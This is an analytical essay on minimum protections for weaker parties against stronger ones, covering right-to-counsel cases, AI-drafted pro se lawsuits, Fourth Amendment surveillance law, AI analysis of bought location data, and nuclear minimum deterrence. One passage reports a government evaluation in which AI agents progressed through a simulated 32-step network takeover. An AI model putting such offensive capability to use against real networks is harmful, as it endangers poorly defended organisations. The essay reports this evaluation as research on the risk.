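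Twenty-one years later, in *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how good the lawyer must be. David Washington had pleaded guilty to three murders in Florida. Before the sentencing hearing, his lawyer did not request a psychiatric examination or look for character witnesses beyond Washington's wife and mother, and the judge sentenced Washington to death. Fourteen friends, neighbours and relatives later said they would have testified for him. The Court held that a defendant who complains of a bad lawyer must prove both that the lawyer's work was unreasonable by professional standards and that there is a reasonable probability the result would have been different without the errors. Judges must also strongly presume that the lawyer acted reasonably.

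Washington could prove neither. His lawyer relied on the remorse Washington had already expressed in court, partly because new evidence would have let the state cross-examine him and call its own psychiatrists. The justices found this choice reasonable and thought the missing evidence would not have changed the sentence.

The minimum standard set by Strickland can change, because judges measure a lawyer against "prevailing professional norms". If most defence lawyers began to use AI to search police records, a defence lawyer who did not might eventually count as incompetent. But the standard does not change if only prosecutors improve.

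The justices decided a companion case, *U.S. v. Cronic*, on the same day, and in it the gap between the two sides was unusually easy to see. The government had accused Cronic of running a fraud that moved over $9.4 million in cheques between banks in Florida and Oklahoma. His own lawyer withdrew shortly before the trial. The judge appointed a young property lawyer who had never taken part in a jury trial and gave him 25 days to prepare, although the government had investigated for four and a half years. Cronic received a 25-year sentence. The appeals court had compared those 25 days with the government's years of work and had overturned the conviction.

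The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Cronic* (1984) reversed that decision. The justices held that the length of the government's investigation was not necessarily relevant to whether a competent lawyer could prepare in 25 days. Prosecutors had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the defence only had to answer their case. The government had also made the defence lawyer's work easier by sorting thousands of bank records. Nobody disputed the payments themselves, so the only real question for the jury was whether Cronic had intended to defraud anyone. The justices quoted an earlier judge's remark that the two sides in a trial need not be closely matched in skill, but that a trial must not be "a sacrifice of unarmed prisoners to gladiators". They sent the case back so that Cronic could try to prove specific errors under Strickland.

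This is a good argument that a large gap can be fair. The burden of proof works like a handicap on the stronger party. In the contest formula with r = 1, a defendant with 10 units has a 10% chance against a prosecutor with 90. If the rules make each of the defendant's units count nine times as much, the chance rises to 50%. But if the prosecutor's resources then grow tenfold, it falls to 9%. A handicap therefore offsets a gap of a certain size and has to grow with the gap.

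The Court allowed one exception that might cover such growth. Judges may presume that a trial was unfair if even a fully competent lawyer could hardly have helped. Its example was *Powell v. Alabama* (1932), in which young men on trial for their lives had no lawyer with definite responsibility for them until the day of the trial. A defendant whose competent lawyer is merely outspent would struggle to qualify for the exception.

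### Two defendants against McDonald's

The European Court of Human Rights' *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005) concerned a civil case, a kind of case the American right to counsel does not cover. In 1990 McDonald's sued five people linked to London Greenpeace, a small campaign group, for libel. The group's leaflet had accused the company of destroying rainforest, exploiting children through advertising and selling unhealthy food, among other things. Three of them apologised. Helen Steel and David Morris refused, and they defended themselves because British legal aid did not cover libel.

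The trial ran from June 1994 to December 1996 and took 313 days in court, longer than any other in English history. The judge heard 130 witnesses, and the documents came to about 40,000 pages.

| | Steel and Morris | McDonald's |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Part-time bar work at about £65 a week; state benefits | Worldwide sales of about $30 billion in 1995 |
| Money for the case | About £40,000 in donations | Over £10 million, by an estimate the UK government cited |
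| Lawyers at the trial | Volunteers on three occasions | Senior and junior libel barristers throughout, with solicitors |
| Witnesses in court | 59 | 71 |
| Transcripts after July 1995 | Cheap copies, three weeks late | Daily copies |

English law also required the defendants, who were the weaker side, to prove that their allegations were true, whereas in Cronic's case the burden of proof fell on the stronger side. Steel and Morris made mistakes that a lawyer would probably have avoided. For instance, when they appealed against one ruling, they withdrew six of their seven arguments because they wrongly believed they could raise them again later.

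They still proved several of their claims, including that McDonald's exploited children through advertising and was responsible for cruelty to some animals, but they lost on many others. After an appeal, Steel owed £36,000 and Morris £40,000. Steel's share was more than ten years of her wages as a bar worker. By 2005, McDonald's had not tried to collect the money.

### What the European judges required

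In 2005 the judges found unanimously that Britain had violated the pair's rights to a fair trial and to freedom of expression (Voorhoof, 2005, *Case of Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom*). They considered what was at stake, how complex the case was and how well the two could defend themselves.

The judges compared the case with McVicar's libel case, in which they had not required legal aid. McVicar was an experienced journalist who had to prove one main allegation in a trial of just over two weeks, and a specialist solicitor represented him before the trial and on appeal. Steel and Morris had to prove many allegations, on subjects from nutrition to deforestation. The judges accepted that the English courts had given the two a great deal of help, but did not think this could replace an experienced libel lawyer who knew the case. They concluded that such a large difference in legal help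 was bound to cause unfairness in a case this demanding.

The British government had objected that taxpayers should not have to put the two on an equal footing with McDonald's. The judges agreed that a state need not ensure total equality, but said it must give each side a reasonable opportunity to present its case without a substantial disadvantage. It may do so by simplifying the procedure instead of paying for lawyers, and it may refuse legal aid to people who can afford a lawyer or have little prospect of success. The judges also declined to stop large companies from suing for libel or to free defendants from having to prove their claims. Britain had to pay the pair €35,000 and their costs in Strasbourg, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

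So the judges found the unfairness by comparing the two sides' legal resources, but a guaranteed minimum of legal help might have been enough to repair it. If Steel and Morris had had one good libel lawyer throughout, McDonald's could probably have kept its larger team without violating their rights. Under the European standard, unlike the American one, a court would have to look again if McDonald's then hired fifty more lawyers and produced more paperwork than that one lawyer could handle. The European standard can therefore respond to a rival's growing resources without capping what the rival spends.

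The test is vague. The judges gave no ratio at which a disadvantage becomes substantial, and people can find out that they were below the threshold only after years of litigation. The test also gives defendants without a lawyer a reason not to fight hard, because any success can be used as evidence that they didn't need one. The government made this argument about the pair's partial success, and the judges replied that the pair might have won more with a lawyer.

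The pair's success also shows that money alone is an incomplete measure of a side's resources. With r = 1, £40,000 against £10 million gives a 0.4% chance, and they did much better than that. The £40,000 excludes the volunteers' time, the judges' help and years of the defendants' own work.

### Equal lawyers, unequal players

Even if a state gave everyone a lawyer as good as their opponent's, one side might still have a lasting advantage. The American legal scholar Marc Galanter explained why in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). He divided parties into "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, and "repeat players", such as insurers and landlords, who do so all the time. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, by Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, describes this as explaining trial results by the structure of the legal system.

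A repeat player can use what it learns from each case to draft its next contract. It can also choose which cases to fight. For example, an insurer might face ten claims of £10,000 that depend on the same unclear clause, and the first ruling will decide 1,000 later claims. Both sides have equally good lawyers in every case. Five claimants have sympathetic facts and an 80% chance of winning, and the other five have a 20% chance. If a random case comes to court first, the insurer has a 50% chance of a favourable ruling.

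But the insurer can pay the five strong claimants in full and go to court only against the weak ones, which raises its chance of a favourable rule to 80%. Paying the strong claimants costs £50,000, about £10,000 more than the insurer could expect to lose by fighting them. The later claims are worth £10 million, so the better odds save it £3 million on average. Even a good lawyer can hardly advise a client with a strong claim to refuse full payment for the benefit of strangers. The insurer can therefore shape the rule for later claimants even when every claimant has equal representation.

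The evidence on who wins fits this account. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* reviews studies in which governments have generally done better than businesses, and businesses better than individuals. Win rates alone can't show how much of this advantage comes from experience, since governments may also have stronger cases or avoid weak ones.

One remedy is for one-shotters to act together. Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead* notes that Galanter asked whether people with few resources could achieve reform by co-ordinating. A tenants' association that supports many cases can remember what happened in earlier ones, and can help a member turn down a settlement so that a court has to rule. This still affects only disputes that reach a court. *A Classic at 25* makes the broader criticism that success in court explains relatively little of the power of the "haves". For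 example, an employer who can dismiss a worker for complaining may never face a lawsuit.

### AI help for people without lawyers

Chatbots now offer cheap legal help to people who have no lawyer, and more people are representing themselves in court. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined over 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. The share in which someone represented themselves had stayed near 11% for two decades, then rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that self-represented people filed about 23,000 new lawsuits a year between 2005 and 2022, and 41,490 in 2025. An AI detector flagged 1% of the complaints that Shah and Levy sampled from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

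Shah and Levy acknowledge that this doesn't prove AI caused the rise. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts suggests that consumer debt may have contributed, and notes that such lawsuits also rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. But the recent rise is much larger. It is also concentrated in cases that depend on a well-organised account of the facts, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and almost absent from patent cases, as one would expect if AI had made complaints easier to write.

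More people are getting into court, but there is little sign that they do better there. Self-represented plaintiffs already lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared recent complaints by self-represented people with and without signs of AI drafting. Those with signs of AI drafting cited more legal authorities, but were dismissed more often (61.1% versus 53.6%) and were no more likely to win.

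AI may still have helped the people who used it. Suppose half of them would have sued anyway, and AI cut their dismissal rate from 54% to 50%. If the other half had weaker cases that they could not have written up before, and courts dismissed 72% of those, the dismissal rate for the whole group would be 61%. AI may also have made some complaints worse by inventing authorities. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), there appears to be no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing.

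Judges' time is another constraint. Shah and Levy found that the number of documents and orders per court in the early months of self-represented cases had risen by 158% by mid-2025. Steel and Morris relied on patient judges, and judges with far more filings to read may be less patient.

These studies provide little evidence about the gap, because they don't measure how much AI helped the banks, employers and agencies on the other side. Shah and Levy mainly follow self-represented cases over time, and Cohen-Sasson compares self-represented plaintiffs with one another. Cohen-Sasson notes that most research on AI and law has concerned lawyers and courts, including tools for legal research, document review and predicting results, all of which a well-funded party can buy. The table uses invented numbers, again with r = 1, to show why AI's effect on the other side matters.

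| Effect of AI | Weaker party | Opponent | Weaker party's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Triples the weaker party's means | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| Triples both | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| Triples the weaker party's, multiplies the opponent's by six | 30 | 540 | 5% |

In the last three rows the weaker party gains the same amount, so measuring only that gain would not distinguish these rows. This problem also applies to AI agents that bargain for people. To measure the gap, researchers would need to know what both sides used in each case and compare the results with those of similar cases in which only one side, or neither, had AI.

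## Surveillance: basic rights when the standard threats change

A party to a lawsuit knows who the opponent is, but people whose movements a government tracks, or whose hospital a hacker attacks, often find out too late to defend themselves. They depend on protection that others have set up in advance. In *Basic Rights* (1980, later editions 1996 and 2020), the American philosopher Henry Shue explained how much such protection everyone can demand.

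### Security, subsistence and liberty

Shue holds that a person with a moral right to something can justifiably demand that society guarantee her actual enjoyment of it against standard threats. A constitution may promise freedom of assembly, but if the police stand by while gangs beat everyone who attends a meeting, citizens do not enjoy that freedom.

A right is basic if people need it to enjoy any other right. Security against assault, torture and murder is basic, because anyone who can credibly threaten a woman with violence can stop her from voting, worshipping or going to court. Shue makes the same claim about subsistence. Waldron's *Security As A Basic Right* quotes him as saying that nobody can fully enjoy any right without "the essentials for a reasonably healthy and active life". Nickel's *Poverty and Rights* gives Shue's list of these essentials as clean air and water, adequate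 food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive healthcare.

Shue also counts some liberties as basic rights, mainly political participation and freedom of movement. A dictator may keep people safe and well fed, but without these liberties they, like the kindly master's slave, do not have security and food as rights.

Critics doubt that any right is basic in this strong sense. Yonehara (2021), in *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?*, notes that the philosopher Thomas Pogge offers a counterexample. Another possible counterexample is a hermit who practises his religion for decades without police protection because nobody bothers him. Shue could reply that the hermit has been lucky, and that a right requires a guarantee. Even if this reply fails, most people still need security to enjoy most rights.

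### Protection that rises with the threat

Society has to protect people only against standard threats, which are ordinary, serious and remediable. These include assault by a neighbour but not a falling meteorite. Shue thought that which threats are standard, and which of them a society can feasibly counter, are largely empirical questions whose answers change with the situation.

Every basic right gives rise to three duties:

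- **To avoid depriving** people of what they have a right to.
- **To protect** them from deprivation by others, both by enforcing the duty to avoid depriving and by designing institutions that don't give anyone strong incentives to violate it.
- **To aid** people who have been deprived.

Shue illustrates the need for protection with a landowner who stops growing black beans for his village and signs a contract to grow flowers for export instead. Beans become scarcer and more expensive, and the poorest children go hungry. The landowner has not attacked anyone, but a society that guarantees subsistence has to prevent such contracts from having this effect or feed the families afterwards.

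When threats change, the same right can require different protection. In the earlier example of the town wall, Shue's theory would guarantee the townspeople safety rather than a ten-metre wall. If attackers acquire eleven-metre ladders, the town has to build a higher wall or take the ladders away. The floor therefore depends on what attackers can do.

A threat counts as standard only if it is remediable. If an attacker became so strong that no practical protection worked, the danger would no longer count as a standard threat, and society would owe people less just when they needed more. But society may still be able to remedy the danger by restraining the attacker. Shue's duty to protect covers both shielding victims and restraining attackers, so guaranteeing a minimum level of security can require a limit on how strong attackers become.

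### From beepers to phone records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution gives people a right against unreasonable searches and seizures by the government, which covers their homes and belongings as well as their bodies. The police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and a judge must find probable cause before issuing one. They do not need a warrant for actions that do not legally count as a search.

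This right mainly protects privacy, whereas Shue's is a right to physical security. But if officials can look up who attended a rally or visited a lawyer, they can more easily arrest or intimidate those people, which threatens the liberties that Shue counts as basic.

For a long time, the high cost of following people in public was Americans' main protection against it. In 2014 the lawyer Kevin Bankston and the technologist Ashkan Soltani estimated that secretly following a suspect by car cost about $275 an hour, while a GPS device used for 28 days cost about 36 cents an hour. At those prices, $1 million would pay to follow five people by car for 28 days, or about 4,100 people with GPS devices. Most people could therefore lose their protection without any change in the law.

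The US Supreme Court has responded to cheaper surveillance in a series of cases.

| Case | What the police used | Police acted | Court ruled | A search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts* | A radio beeper that helped officers follow a car | 1980 | 1983 | No |
| *Kyllo* | A thermal imager aimed at a house | 1992 | 2001 | Yes |
| *Jones* | A GPS device on a car for 28 days | 2005 | 2012 | Yes |
| *Carpenter* | A phone company's location records for a suspect | 2011 | 2018 | Yes |
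| *Chatrie* | Google's location records for phones near a bank | 2019 | 2026 | Yes |

In *Knotts*, the justices warned that different principles might apply if technology allowed more sweeping surveillance. In *Kyllo*, federal agents measured the heat coming from a house in Oregon to find out whether the owner was growing marijuana under lamps. The majority ruled that this was a search, reasoning that the Fourth Amendment should preserve the degree of privacy Americans had when it took effect.

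Five justices reasoned in *Jones* that people had never expected the police to record a car's every movement for weeks, because doing so used to be too difficult and expensive. *Carpenter* extended this reasoning to phone location records, which also let officers look back at the movements of someone they had not suspected at the time.

### Kerr's theory and its critics

The law professor Orin Kerr (2011) argued in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* that courts have long made such corrections. He begins with an imaginary "Year Zero", in which neither criminals nor police have any tools. When a new tool makes evidence much easier to obtain, judges tend to tighten the rules on the police, and when one makes it much harder, they tend to loosen them. Cars, for example, let criminals drive away with the evidence, so the courts now allow officers to search a car without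 a warrant. In Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr describes this kind of adjustment as the Supreme Court's "adopted methodology".

Unlike a floor, Kerr's balance can lower protection against surveillance as well as raise it. If criminals begin to encrypt their messages, judges have a reason to weaken everyone's protection, including that of innocent people. A follower of Shue would accept this weakening only if the police could no longer protect people from violence without it.

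The lawyer Scott Greenfield objects that the balance should be between the police and citizens, not between the police and criminals. *Scott Greenfield reviews Orin Kerr's new article* (Blackman, 2011) quotes his argument that law-abiding people also suffer intrusions, but the public never learns about them. Greenfield adds that the balance depends on the views of as few as five justices.

Slobogin (2012) points out that the theory does not fit a remark in *Kyllo* suggesting that police may look inside a home without a warrant if they use technology in "general public use". If courts followed that remark, people would lose protection as thermal cameras became common, which is when they would need it most.

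Slobogin also considers the theory a form of originalism, the view that judges should apply the Constitution as people understood it when it was adopted. Kerr replies in *Defending Equilibrium Adjustment*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, that his theory is about maintaining the status quo. But if judges restore only the most recent balance, small losses can accumulate. If each of five rulings restored 90% of the protection that existed before the latest invention, people would end up with 59% of the protection they started with.

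### How *Chatrie* ended

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, but the robber had appeared to be talking on a phone. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. Google gave them anonymous records for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

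In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the government conducted a search when it obtained location records, even though the records covered only two hours and Google held them. Justice Elena Kagan compared them with the records in *Carpenter*, where a phone company had logged Carpenter's location about 101 times a day, each time placing him within an area of at least an eighth of a square mile. Google typically logged a user's location 720 times a day, to within about 20 metres.

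The justices did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and sent the case back to the federal appeals court. That court may let prosecutors use the evidence because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, put Chatrie's chances of having it excluded at "virtually zero". He also objected that bank records can reveal as much about a person's life, yet the police need no warrant for them.

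Legal scholars disagree about how far the ruling goes. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr calls it surprising and expansive, and says people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes it as mainly a modest extension of *Carpenter* that removes the time limit. Both descriptions are fair because the holding covers only phone location data, while the majority's reasoning could cover much else people do on their phones.

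The ruling came too late to affect most geofence warrants for this data. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the location records from its own servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. This engineering decision gave users stronger protection almost a year before the Court ruled, but they have no guarantee that Google will keep the design.

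### AI and the data that governments buy

The police in *Chatrie* demanded records from Google, but governments can also buy data. Many phone apps sell their users' locations to data brokers, who resell them to customers that include government agencies. The ruling does not settle whether an agency needs a warrant to buy data that it would need a warrant to demand. In April 2024 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying such data without a warrant, but the Senate never voted on it.

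Analyzing the data used to be expensive even when collecting it was cheap. Suppose an analyst needs five hours, at $50 an hour, to work out from someone's records where they worship, whom they meet and what they believe. Doing this for a million people costs $250 million. If an AI system can do it for $1 per person, the cost falls to $1 million. In *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant*, Jacobs quotes the computer scientist Jason Hong, who expects that when costs fall this sharply, law enforcement may be more inclined to use such tools "all the time".

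American agencies have begun to combine bought or bulk data with automated analysis:

- In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for a system to help select people for deportation and track their departures.
- In September 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that ICE was buying a tool that draws on location data from hundreds of millions of phones.
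- In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders for apparent support of Hamas. Three trade unions sued in October, arguing that the government's monitoring of visa holders' posts suppresses lawful speech.
- In March 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told senators that the bureau buys commercially available data.

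These reports show what agencies buy and intend to do, but not how accurate the tools are or how many people they have harmed. Shue's theory does not require waiting for that evidence. Reeves (2015), in *Standard Threats*, argues that human rights largely protect people from risks that others impose on them, not only from harm itself. A file that lets officials find everyone who attended a protest creates such a risk before anyone misuses it.

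In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed whether an AI company could provide the missing protection. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, but wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the government can lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In March, OpenAI amended its own Pentagon contract to exclude intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses purchased data.

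Amodei identified a real weakness in the Pentagon's assurance, because a promise of lawful use restricts little where the law has not caught up with technology. But a contract is also a weak guarantee. It covers only one company's models, the people it protects can't enforce it, and the government can look for a supplier that imposes fewer restrictions.

### Cyberattacks become an ordinary danger

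AI can also strengthen private attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, measured how far AI agents could get in a 32-step cyberattack to take over a simulated company network. In March 2026 its researchers reported that, with the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model from August 2024 to 9.8 for one from February 2026. In April the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

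The simulated network had no active defenders, and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore do not show that the model could take over a well-defended network. They are more relevant to organisations with few defences.

The danger can rise suddenly because an attack needs every step to succeed. Suppose each of the 32 steps succeeds independently with the same probability.

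| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 96% | 27% |
| 99% | 72% |

A hospital that judged its security by whether anyone had broken in so far would notice little until attackers were already very capable.

Skilled attackers have limited time, so they have had reason to concentrate on targets worth the effort. If AI greatly reduces the effort a skilled attack takes, such attacks may become an ordinary danger for a dentist's surgery or a small charity. They would then be a standard threat in Shue's sense, and the surgery's patients could demand protection that would have been excessive before.

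Defenders can use the same AI systems to find and repair weaknesses. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations for this purpose, which amounts to a temporary gap limit in the defenders' favour. The head start helps other people only if suppliers distribute the repairs and users install them before attackers have similar tools. Unlike a nuclear state facing another, a household can't deter a hacker by threatening to retaliate, so it depends heavily on others to do this work.

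### Can guarantees keep pace, and who pays?

In the four cases where the Supreme Court found a search, it ruled six to nine years after the police had acted. If the police's tracking capability doubles every two years, it grows about elevenfold in seven years. Kerr nevertheless recommends that the Court wait until a technology stabilises, because early rulings are more likely to be mistaken. This is reasonable if the technology does stabilise. But by the time the Court ruled in *Chatrie*, Google had already put the records out of reach, and agencies were buying location data from brokers.

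Bankston and Soltani suggested a rule that would adjust sooner: if a new technique makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper than the method it replaces, courts should treat it as a violation of people's expectations of privacy. GPS tracking would clearly qualify, since it costs less than a seven-hundredth as much as following a car. The tenfold figure is somewhat arbitrary, and agencies might dispute the costs, but judges could apply the rule to AI analysis without first deciding how intimate each kind of data is.

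This protection costs money. A post on Oxford University Press's blog uses Shue's work to point out that even rights to be left alone require security, legal and judicial services. If the cost of protecting each clinic from hackers started at €10,000 a year and doubled annually, it would reach €320,000 after five years, and few clinics could pay. But some protection is much cheaper when people share it. If a software company spends €1 million repairing a weakness in a program with ten million users, the repair costs 10 cents per user. A society can therefore raise everyone's minimum protection against hacking more cheaply than it can give everyone a good lawyer, provided it makes software companies responsible for repairs.

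Protection against unlawful searches depends partly on defendants who are willing to challenge them in court. Chatrie fought the warrant for years and may gain nothing from his victory, although hundreds of millions of Americans benefit. Most people whose data the police collect have even less reason to go to court, because they never learn about the collection.

### When the guarantor is the threat

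The duties in Shue's theory require a strong protector, so the theory faces the problem that Simpson raised for republicans. Woodward (2002), in *Shue on Basic Rights*, argues that the theory implies a duty to establish a world government, whose coercive power would undermine other rights the theory implies. National governments pose the same problem, since a government that can search homes to catch murderers can also use that power against its critics.

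The Fourth Amendment deals with this by dividing the guarantor, so that a police officer who wants to search a house has to convince a judge who gains nothing from the search. This fails when the officer can avoid the judge, as an agency does when it buys data without a warrant. It also fails if the judge approves too much at once. The warrant in *Chatrie* let officers decide which users to investigate further, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that they first asked for more data on all 19 users. They narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

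AI may remove another restraint on surveillance, the need for many people to carry it out. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people full time in a country of about 16 million. Any of them could refuse an order, do the work badly or tell someone about it. If software reads the files, a government needs the cooperation of far fewer people. Giving all citizens better encryption would protect some messages but would not stop officials from buying their location data or filming them in the street. To restore the earlier level of security, a society has to restrict what its own government may collect, buy and analyse, and give judges the power to enforce those limits.

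## Nuclear weapons: minimum deterrence against a stronger state

Unlike a household facing a hacker, a state with nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger attacker by threatening to retaliate. Britain has about 225 nuclear warheads and Russia about 4,400. In a contest with r = 1, Britain would have a 5% chance of winning. Yet Russia has strong reasons not to attack, because a few surviving British warheads could destroy Moscow and other cities. To deter Russia, Britain only needs to be able to inflict losses greater than anything Russia could gain by attacking.

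Minimum deterrence is the policy of holding only the nuclear force needed to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation after a first strike, whatever the size of the rival's arsenal. It is the strongest precedent for a minimum level of power that is enough even against a far stronger party.

### How many warheads arrive

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them. The warheads that survive must then get past the attacker's defences. The number that reach their targets is

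arriving warheads = arsenal × survival rate × penetration rate

Suppose a state has 200 warheads, 20% would survive a first strike, and half of the survivors would reach their targets. Then 200 × 20% × 50% = 20 warheads would reach their targets. If 20 are enough to deter the rival, the state is safe whether the rival has 500 or 5,000, as long as the extra warheads don't change either rate.

Better technology can change both. If the rival learns to find hidden missiles and survival falls to 2%, only two warheads arrive. The next table shows how many warheads the state would need for 20 to arrive.

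| Survival rate | 50% get through | 25% get through | 10% get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 160 | 400 |
| 20% | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The state could respond to better detection by putting its warheads on quieter submarines, which would raise their survival rate. Building 1,800 more warheads is rarely the best response.

British governments set their minimum force at what it would take to destroy Moscow. When the Soviet Union built missile interceptors around the city, Britain spent about £1 billion on a missile upgrade called Chevaline, which replaced one of the three warheads on each missile with decoys. Britain expected more warheads to get past the interceptors this way, even though it could launch fewer.

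The averages in the formula can mislead because a minimum deterrent, like the town wall in the first section, can fail all at once. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, reports that Britain keeps one submarine with about 40 warheads at sea at any time. If a surprise attack destroyed everything in port, those warheads, 18% of the arsenal, would survive, and if half of them got through, about 20 would reach their targets. If Russia found and destroyed that submarine too, none would.

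### How governments have defined "enough"

In the 1960s the US defence secretary Robert McNamara tried to quantify how much nuclear force was enough. By 1968 his standard, called assured destruction, was the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry after absorbing a first strike. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked for him, published the estimates behind the standard in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971).

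| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

Increasing the number of warheads from 100 to 400 would destroy another 17% of Soviet industry, but increasing it from 400 to 1,600 would destroy only 1% more. McNamara could therefore give a reason for stopping at about 400, which most defenders of a welfare threshold can't do for theirs. His standard did not keep the whole American stockpile small, which peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, partly because the armed forces also wanted weapons for battlefields and for striking Soviet forces.

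Others thought far fewer warheads would be enough. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that political leaders would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophe. The formula gives the size of the arsenal only after someone has decided how much destruction is enough to deter. If 20% of warheads survive and half of those get through, a state needs ten warheads to deliver one and 4,000 to deliver 400.

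President Richard Nixon said in 1969 that he preferred "sufficiency" to either superiority or parity. His administration adopted four criteria for it that June. The first was a reliable ability to retaliate. Another was that the Soviet Union should not be able to cause significantly more death and damage in a war than it would suffer. That criterion limits the gap between the two sides' losses, so Nixon's "sufficiency" was partly comparative.

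French strategists called their policy deterrence of the strong by the weak. General Pierre Gallois argued that a small force could protect France if the damage it threatened exceeded what an attacker would gain by conquering France. By this reasoning, France could threaten less damage than a superpower would need to, because conquering France would gain an attacker less. Later presidents promised "strict sufficiency", which the Warsaw research centre OSW (2026) describes as limiting warheads to the minimum that makes deterrence credible. France thus set itself both a minimum and a maximum number of warheads.

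The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev spoke of "reasonable sufficiency" in 1986 and extended the idea to conventional forces. Under defensive sufficiency, a state keeps enough troops and weapons to repel an invasion but not enough to launch one. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from eastern Europe.

Defensive sufficiency lets two rivals be secure at the same time, but it works only across a smaller gap than nuclear deterrence does. By a common military rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break through a prepared position. If that is right, two armies are both safe as long as neither is three times as strong as the other, so defensive sufficiency amounts to a gap limit of three to one. Britain, by contrast, relies on its nuclear force at a ratio of about twenty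 to one.

China kept the smallest force relative to its rivals. It tested a bomb in 1964, promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States. It stored warheads separately from missiles. Chinese leaders seem to have thought that an American president could never be sure of destroying all the missiles.

### Arsenals in 2026

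The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates of the warheads in each state's military stockpile, leaving out those that await dismantling.

| State | January 2025 | January 2026 | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | Most of the rise reflects a new estimate |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | Replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers |
| China | 600 | 620 | New missile silos and early-warning satellites |
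| France | 290 | 290 | Announced an increase in March 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Raised its ceiling from 225 to 260 in 2021 |
| India | 180 | 190 | May have begun to send warheads to sea |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Developing a missile with several warheads |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | New construction at its nuclear centre |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | Has material for at least 90 |

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have less than a sixth of Russia's stockpile, and none of them seems to think it needs as many warheads as Russia to be safe. But all nine are improving their weapons. Kristensen and Korda suggest that the most important reason may be that states want to keep a secure ability to retaliate as their rivals' attacking forces and defences improve. A state can keep that ability without having as many warheads as its rival, but it still has to respond to what the rival builds.

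### France raises its minimum

On 2 March 2026, at the base for France's nuclear submarines, President Emmanuel Macron ordered the first increase in French warheads since 1992. The *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026) gives several reasons, including rivals' improving defences and the possibility that adversaries might act together. Macron said that deterrence does not require symmetrical arsenals, and that one French submarine carries as much explosive power as all the bombs that fell on Europe in the Second World War.

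Suppose France wanted 20 warheads to reach one hostile country, and expected 20% of its arsenal to survive an attack and 50% of the surviving warheads to penetrate the country's defences. It would need 200 warheads. If it wanted 20 warheads to reach each of two countries, and better defences cut penetration to 40%, it would need 500 at the same survival rate. France would have to more than double its arsenal even though neither country had built more warheads.

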